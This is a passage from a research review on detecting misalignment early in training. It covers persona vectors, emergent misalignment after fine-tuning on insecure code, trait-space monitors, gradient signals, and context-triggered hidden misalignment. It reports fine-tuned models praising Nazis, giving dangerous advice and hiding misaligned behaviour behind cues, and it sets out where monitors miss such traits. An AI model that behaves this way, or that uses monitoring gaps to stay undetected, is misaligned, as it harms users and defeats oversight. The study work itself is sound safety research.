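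In OLMo 3 7B, they fitted the relationship between such measures and benchmark accuracy on checkpoints up to step 80,000, then used it to predict accuracy at step 1.4 million. The average error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 when they used loss and 5.5 when they used the amount of training. The new measures did best on only five of the ten benchmarks, and on one of the others their error was 6.9 points while the simplest method was almost exact.

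Patel and colleagues do not make clear whether, in this test, they extrapolated the measures to the last step or took them from the finished model. The test would be a forecast from early checkpoints alone only if they extrapolated. In a separate test, they extrapolated the measures from the first 350,000 steps to about four times that many steps, with an average error of 3% of each measure's range. All of these results come from a single pretraining run.

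These methods predict scores and suit benchmarks that improve gradually. For skills that appear suddenly, *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes fine-tuning models on a task that requires the skill. This brings out the skill in weaker models than would otherwise show it, which can give developers a preview.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, used a model's internals to predict when one skill, induction, would suddenly appear. Induction heads depend on a simpler head that attends to the previous token. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds and recorded an alarm whenever the simpler head's score passed a fixed threshold.

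Induction emerged between steps 5,650 and 7,400, depending on the run, and the alarms came in almost the same order across runs, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The median alarm came 975 steps before induction emerged, about 15% of the training up to that point. A rule based on the loss ranked the runs just as well but typically gave only 50 steps' warning, when the change was already under way. The timing therefore varied from run to run, as in Baherwani and colleagues' experiments, but was predictable within each run.

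The number of steps between the alarm and the skill depended on the training settings. Halving the learning rate made the gap 2.3 times as long. The ratio was steadier. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at about 84% of the time to emergence, which gives a simple rule:

predicted step = 1.19 × step of the alarm

An alarm at step 5,000 would predict induction at about step 5,950. Howe set a range around this rule in advance, from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step, and tested it with a new learning rate. Induction appeared within that range in all five runs.

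However, the simpler head doesn't always lead to induction. Howe designed a language in which looking at the previous token was useful even without induction, then trained ten models on it that had no way to learn induction. The alarm went off in all ten. Also requiring early signs of copying in the model's predictions removed the false alarms. In models that could learn induction, the combined alarm went off a median of 1,900 steps before induction appeared.

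The simpler head also formed before induction in public checkpoints of Pythia, OLMo and OLMo 2, but the checkpoints are too widely spaced to test the rule precisely. The forecasts cover one skill in very small models, and they worked because researchers already knew which component to watch. Howe notes that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor.

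## Could the order give early warning of an unwanted concept?

Monitors can already detect a harmful trait during fine-tuning with few errors, but they rarely do so before the model starts to behave badly. An early warning needs a measurable change that comes before the behaviour and doesn't occur in runs that turn out fine. Howe's alarm for induction worked because a known component forms before induction does. The model's internal direction for a trait such as malice forms so early in ordinary training that a developer can learn very little from its appearance, even though it is the obvious thing to watch.

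### Malice in pretraining

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that strengthens or weakens a character trait in its text. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) follows the vectors for four traits through 17 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B: evil, sycophancy (agreeing with the user even when the user is wrong), impoliteness and humour.

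A model early in pretraining can't follow an instruction such as "be evil", so the researchers gave it a character to write about. One prompt says that Alex wants to cause harm and then describes Alex finding a neighbour's wallet. A contrasting prompt makes Alex harmless. They then built and tested each vector in four steps:

1. Let the checkpoint continue both kinds of prompt, using 20 situations and five phrasings of the description.
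2. Ask another language model to score each continuation for the trait and for coherence, and discard those that fail on either.
3. Average the activations over the remaining continuations of each kind. The persona vector is the "evil" average minus the "harmless" average.
4. Steer the model with the vector while it continues neutral prompts, and measure how much the trait score rises.

In the last step, they set the steering strength as a fraction of the activations' typical length. This makes the results comparable across checkpoints, because that length changes a lot during pretraining.

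The first usable vectors appeared within 0.22% of pretraining. The effect of the evil vector levelled off by about 12 billion tokens, while the humour vector barely worked even at the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that the order depends on how common and how simple a trait is in the training text. That is plausible, since humour takes more skill than cruelty, but they studied only four traits and didn't measure how common each was. When they repeated the study on Apertus-8B, a multilingual model, humour was easier to steer.

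These dates are far earlier than the one She and colleagues found for steering towards anger (about 68% of the way through training), but the models, prompts and steering methods all differ.

The true dates could be even earlier, because the method needs the model to write coherent text about a cruel character, and the earliest checkpoints can't. A "usable" vector may also have only a limited effect. In one comparison, steering raised the average evil score from 1.5 to about 13 out of 100, with large differences between answers.

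However, the earliest vectors still steered the finished model after all its post-training, even though they differed a great deal from their final versions, with a cosine of about 0.3. Preference optimisation reduced the effect of the evil vector more than any other stage. The result was weaker in Apertus, where evil vectors from the first 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the chat version.

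Like the truth direction, a direction for malice seems to come from predicting ordinary text, which contains many villains. An alarm that detects this direction would therefore go off in every pretraining run. Concept Energy often rises before a probe can detect a concept, but using it would only make the alarm go off earlier in each run. A useful alarm has to measure how strongly the model uses the direction when nobody has asked it to play a villain.

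### How fine-tuning brings a trait out

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, although its new training data contained only code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). When broad harmful behaviour appears after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task, researchers call it emergent misalignment.

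Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause of emergent misalignment inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations for pretraining text and checked which of its 2.1 million features became more active after harmful fine-tuning. The most important one, which they named "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering the original model towards this feature made it give misaligned answers, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed such answers. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have amplified a character the model had already learned.

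The feature was also a more sensitive measure than the model's answers. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples. With only 5% bad examples, the toxic persona feature was clearly more active, but the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared with 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code.

This comparison is between finished models, so it doesn't measure lead time, the number of training steps between an alarm and the behaviour it warns of. The models with 5% bad data never failed the test, so an alarm for them would have been either false or a sign of something the test had missed. There is some reason to suspect that the test missed something. Dubiński and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on a mixture with 5% insecure code gave misaligned answers when asked to write them as Python strings. But no one seems to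 have measured both the feature and this hidden misalignment in the same models.

### Trait-space monitoring, step by step

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, followed several traits at successive checkpoints. Their method has five steps:

1. Choose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence.
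2. Find a direction for each trait in the model before fine-tuning. Five instructions that express the trait and five that contradict it, each combined with 30 questions, give 150 sets of activations per side. The direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length one.
3. Every 10 steps of fine-tuning, run 115 neutral prompts, average the activations and take the dot product with each direction.
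4. Subtract the values from before fine-tuning, and divide by the length of the original average activations. The seven resulting numbers show how far the model has drifted.
5. Convert the seven numbers into a predicted rate of misaligned answers, and raise an alarm if it exceeds 6%.

The last step needs calibration. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned each model on four data sets and used GPT-4o to grade its answers to test questions at every checkpoint. They then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the misalignment rate from the seven numbers.

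They tested the monitor on three new data sets with four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. With three random seeds each, this gave 36 runs and 468 checkpoints, of which 217 were dangerous, meaning that more than 6% of the graded answers were misaligned. The monitor missed 4 of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones. Other signals did worse:

| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
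|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| A single evil persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The choice of traits matters. The monitor missed 37% of the dangerous checkpoints when the researchers used seven unrelated directions, such as formality and humour, and 44% when they used random directions.

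Harmless fine-tuning also moves a model along these directions, so Nghiem and colleagues ran a control. They took an existing set of extreme-sports questions paired with dangerous answers and had GPT-4o write a sensible answer to each question. They then fine-tuned separate copies of each model on the two sets of answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning on the sensible answers caused 72% as much drift as fine-tuning on the dangerous ones, but only 21% as much predicted misalignment. Across all four models, the monitor missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of safe ones. Its predictions therefore depended on the content of the answers, not just on the fact that the model had changed.

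### Good detection, little warning

In the main test, 24 of the 36 runs became dangerous. This is when the monitor first raised an alarm in those runs:

| First alarm | Runs |
|---|---|
| Before the misalignment rate passed 6% | 4 |
| At the same checkpoint | 16 |
| After it | 4 |

The median lead time was zero, and the average was 0.4 steps. Since the checkpoints were 10 steps apart, the test would have missed a lead of only a few steps, but a lead that short would hardly help a developer.

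Much of this is probably because Nghiem and colleagues trained the monitor to predict the misalignment rate at the current checkpoint, so a perfect monitor would have a lead time of zero. An alarm before the crossing counts as an error in the 2.0% figure. All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous, so the monitor gave advance warning only when it overestimated the current danger. Training it to predict the rate 20 or 30 steps ahead would show whether the activations contain information about later misalignment.

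The share of alarms that are false also depends on how common dangerous checkpoints are. Almost half of the test checkpoints were dangerous. If only 1 in 100 were, a monitor with the same error rates would catch 98 of the 100 dangerous checkpoints in a set of 10,000 and wrongly flag 198 safe ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be false. The evil persona vector would produce about 2,500 false alarms on the same set. The seven-trait monitor might do better than this in practice, because none of its false alarms in the main test came from a run that stayed safe.

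A false alarm does little harm if it only triggers a fuller test of the model, which is how Nghiem and colleagues propose using the monitor. But the monitor must suit the training run. The researchers trained it on runs that used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. When they applied it to full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, it missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. It missed all of them when applied without recalibration to a larger Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Recalibration on the larger model reduced that to 16%. The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned at the start, and recalibration didn't fix this.

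The monitor needs calibration data that include examples of models going wrong, and this is the main obstacle to detecting an unwanted concept that no one has seen before. The monitor missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints when the researchers removed all harmful advice from these data, and 68% when they also removed the extreme-sports data.

### Does misalignment come after the task?

If a model learns its narrow task before it becomes broadly misaligned, developers could stop training in between. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested this on 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, with two random seeds. At successive checkpoints, they had the copies complete sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and another language model scored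 the completions. They counted a model as misaligned if the copy trained on insecure code scored significantly worse than the other.

Only two of the 12 models became misaligned with both seeds, and three more did so with one. These are the seven misaligned runs, each about 40 steps long:

| Model | Seed | Last safe step | Task learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | 8 | 93% |
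| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | 36 | 99% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B | 200 | 12 | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 200 | 32 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 200 | 28 | 87% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before misalignment appeared. Progress on the task is a better guide to when to stop training than the step number, because the last safe step ranged from 8 to 36 and differed by a factor of two between runs of the same model. Stopping at the first checkpoint with at least 90% of the task learned would have avoided measurable misalignment in five of the seven runs.

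This order doesn't necessarily contradict the broad-to-narrow order in Saxe and colleagues' theory, because that theory doesn't apply directly to fine-tuning. The model already has directions for both code and malice, and fine-tuning changes how much it uses them.

The two dates are also measured differently. Task progress is a share of the final score, while misalignment counts only once it is statistically significant. A small increase in misalignment could therefore go unnoticed for several checkpoints, much as an absolute threshold can make verb classes seem to come before individual verbs. In the first DeepSeek-V3.1 run, the score stayed close to normal up to step 8 and then fell sharply, so the delay is probably real there. Whether it is real is harder to judge in runs with weaker effects.

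The order changed when the training data were closer to the behaviour being tested. Schreiber and Goldstein also fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice. All of them became misaligned, on average after learning only 39% of the task. The researchers could not stop any model's training early enough to prevent this and still keep 90% of the task. Reckless medical advice is already harmful, so the task and the misalignment overlap.

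Stopping early may also hide the problem instead of preventing it. On prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as the copy trained on secure code, but the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained, misaligned version.

### Peaks in the gradient

A more general possible warning sign is the gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient at a training step. Recording it takes almost no extra computation. In a 2025 study of emergent misalignment as a phase transition, Arnold and Lörch found that the gradient norm peaked before the model's behaviour changed, which in principle gives some advance warning.

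But a gradient peak doesn't show what is changing. According to Schreiber and Goldstein's summary of the same work, alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total shift in behaviour and worsened last, after the changes in style and persona had peaked. The gradient peak could therefore mostly reflect a change in writing style, which harmless fine-tuning also causes.

The peak may not be reliable either. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model became misaligned, but they saw no clear peak in the gradient norm within any phase, apart from one near step 200 that they considered spurious. The gradient norm spiked clearly when the data changed from risky to safe and back, so an alarm based on it would have gone off when developers switched to safe data to repair the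 model.

Rao and colleagues also checked whether the added LoRA weights changed direction suddenly, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment. They found such a turn in the first phase but not in the later ones, and it didn't consistently match the model's behaviour. The model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples and to resist further harmful training, but this was an artefact of the safe answers being much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again.

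### Alarms that don't name a concept

The local learning coefficient can show that a network has reorganised without showing what it has learned. Other general signals have the same weakness. Researchers have tested some of them more thoroughly in image models, where training runs take little compute and researchers can know the right answer.

Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, proposes a signal that needs no labels. It fits a set of round clusters to the network's activations without affecting the training. The clusters share a tightness, β, which is one divided by their variance. Yang compares this with a critical value:

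β_c = 1 ÷ (largest variance of the activations in any direction)

If the largest variance is 4, the critical value β_c is 0.25. The clusters can all sit in the same place while β is below this value, but above it that arrangement becomes unstable and they start to separate. A ratio β ÷ β_c above 1 therefore suggests that the activations have begun to support distinct groups.

In one test, Yang trained an image model without an important stabilising step. The ratio diverged from that of a healthy run at epoch 2, eight epochs before the accuracy of the model's groupings did. By epoch 50, accuracy was about 25%, compared with 55% in the healthy run. But the ratio also diverged at epoch 2 in a run with much smaller batches, which ended with a higher accuracy of 70%. The early change in the ratio therefore showed that a run differed from the healthy one, but not whether it was getting worse. Yang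 used one seed per condition and chose the thresholds after seeing the results, so the eight-epoch lead is best treated as an example.

In small transformers that grokked modular arithmetic, the same ratio passed 1 within about 40 steps, thousands of steps before the models generalised. But it also passed 1 in models trained without weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero), and these hadn't generalised after 50,000 steps. A developer would have learned from the ratio that generalisation was possible, but not whether it would happen.

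In a stricter test, Kakati (2026, *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*) generated images from three known factors, trained image networks on them without labels, and probed the activations for each factor. In nine of ten standard runs, the networks learned the factors and then abruptly lost part of what they had learned. But the training loss kept falling, and the declining runs scored better than the others on eight of the 11 label-free signals at every checkpoint after the decline began.

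Kakati then tested every signal with three standard methods for detecting sudden changes. Even the best combination, picked after the fact, raised an alarm within ten epochs of the start of the decline in only 9 of 26 cases. It also raised alarms in some runs without a decline.

One signal did much better when Kakati mistakenly calculated it from groups of images that shared one factor but differed in the other two. This version detected most of the declines on time, but it can't serve as a general monitor because it requires knowing the factors in advance. This fits the results for fine-tuning, where the seven alignment-related directions worked much better than unrelated ones. However, the test concerns the loss of wanted concepts in small image networks, and an unwanted concept in a language model could show up differently.

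### Traits that appear only in some contexts

All these alarms depend on the trait appearing in responses to the monitoring prompts. A conditional trait is a conjunction because it appears only when the question leaves room for a harmful answer and a particular context is present.

Dubiński and colleagues created such a trait with 6,000 recipes, in which the fish recipes contained a poisonous ingredient and the others were safe. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures in which 10% to 30% of the recipes were poisonous. The models gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but sometimes did when the same questions had a nautical theme. With 20% poisonous recipes, the model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip, and never to one bored on a road trip.

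The same happened when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even with 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard test, but 25% of the time when asked to fill in a code template. Further training on 10,000 helpful conversations almost removed the misalignment of a model trained only on insecure code, but answers in the template were still about ten times as likely to be misaligned as ordinary ones (0.41%).

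The context that triggers misalignment can be hard to guess. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction that told it to be malicious and evil. The instruction was meant to account for the bad code, so that training would be less likely to make the model malicious in general. After training, the model did behave better when the instruction was absent, but a harmless instruction, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", could bring the misalignment back.

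Conjunctions sometimes form late, so one might expect a conditional trait to form after a plain one. A small calculation shows why it need not. Suppose the model's tendency to give a harmful answer is:

log-odds of harm = b + w × cue

The cue is 1 when the context is present and 0 otherwise. Raising b makes the model harmful everywhere, which is the plain trait, while raising w makes it harmful only with the cue. Suppose 20% of the training examples contain the cue and are harmful, and the rest are harmless. If H is the probability of harm with the cue and P the probability without it, gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 changes the two numbers at each step by:

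change in b = 0.2 × (1 − H) − 0.8 × P

change in w = 0.2 × (1 − H)

Starting from b = −4 and w = 0, this gives:

| Step | Harm without the cue (P) | Harm with the cue (H) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 4% | 10% |
| 10 | 7% | 32% |
| 20 | 10% | 64% |
| 60 | 5% | 85% |

At first P is tiny, so b and w grow at almost the same rate and the harmful examples make the model slightly worse everywhere. The harmless examples then push b back down, while w continues to grow. The plain trait never gets ahead of the conditional one, and it later partly fades. A monitor with a 6% threshold that used only prompts without the cue would raise an alarm around step 8, but by step 60 it would indicate that the model had recovered.

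This toy model has one common cue and no existing personas, so it can't predict what happens in GPT-4o. If every training example contained the cue, b and w would grow equally, and the data alone couldn't separate the two traits. A trigger made of two rare cues would probably take much longer to learn, because few examples would contain both.

The evidence from real models is mixed. Schreiber and Goldstein's models learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned, so harm within the training context came first. But their training data taught that behaviour directly, so this doesn't show when the hidden misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found on unrelated questions arose. Dubiński and colleagues also discuss work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that narrow harmful training produces broad misalignment by default and that narrow misalignment is harder to produce.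 This might suggest that models learn the plain trait first, though what is easier to learn need not be learned first.

Conditional traits can form quickly. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), most models learned a behaviour tied to a hidden trigger within 50 training steps, but the experiment had no version without the trigger for comparison.

No published study seems to have followed a conditional trait and its plain counterpart across the checkpoints of one run. Dubiński and colleagues compared finished models, and Nghiem and colleagues leave deliberately hidden triggers to future work. Researchers could fill this gap fairly simply by saving frequent checkpoints while fine-tuning on a mixture such as the fish recipes, then asking each checkpoint the same questions with and without the nautical theme. Running the trait-space monitor on both sets of questions would also show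 whether it can detect the conditional trait when the cue is absent.
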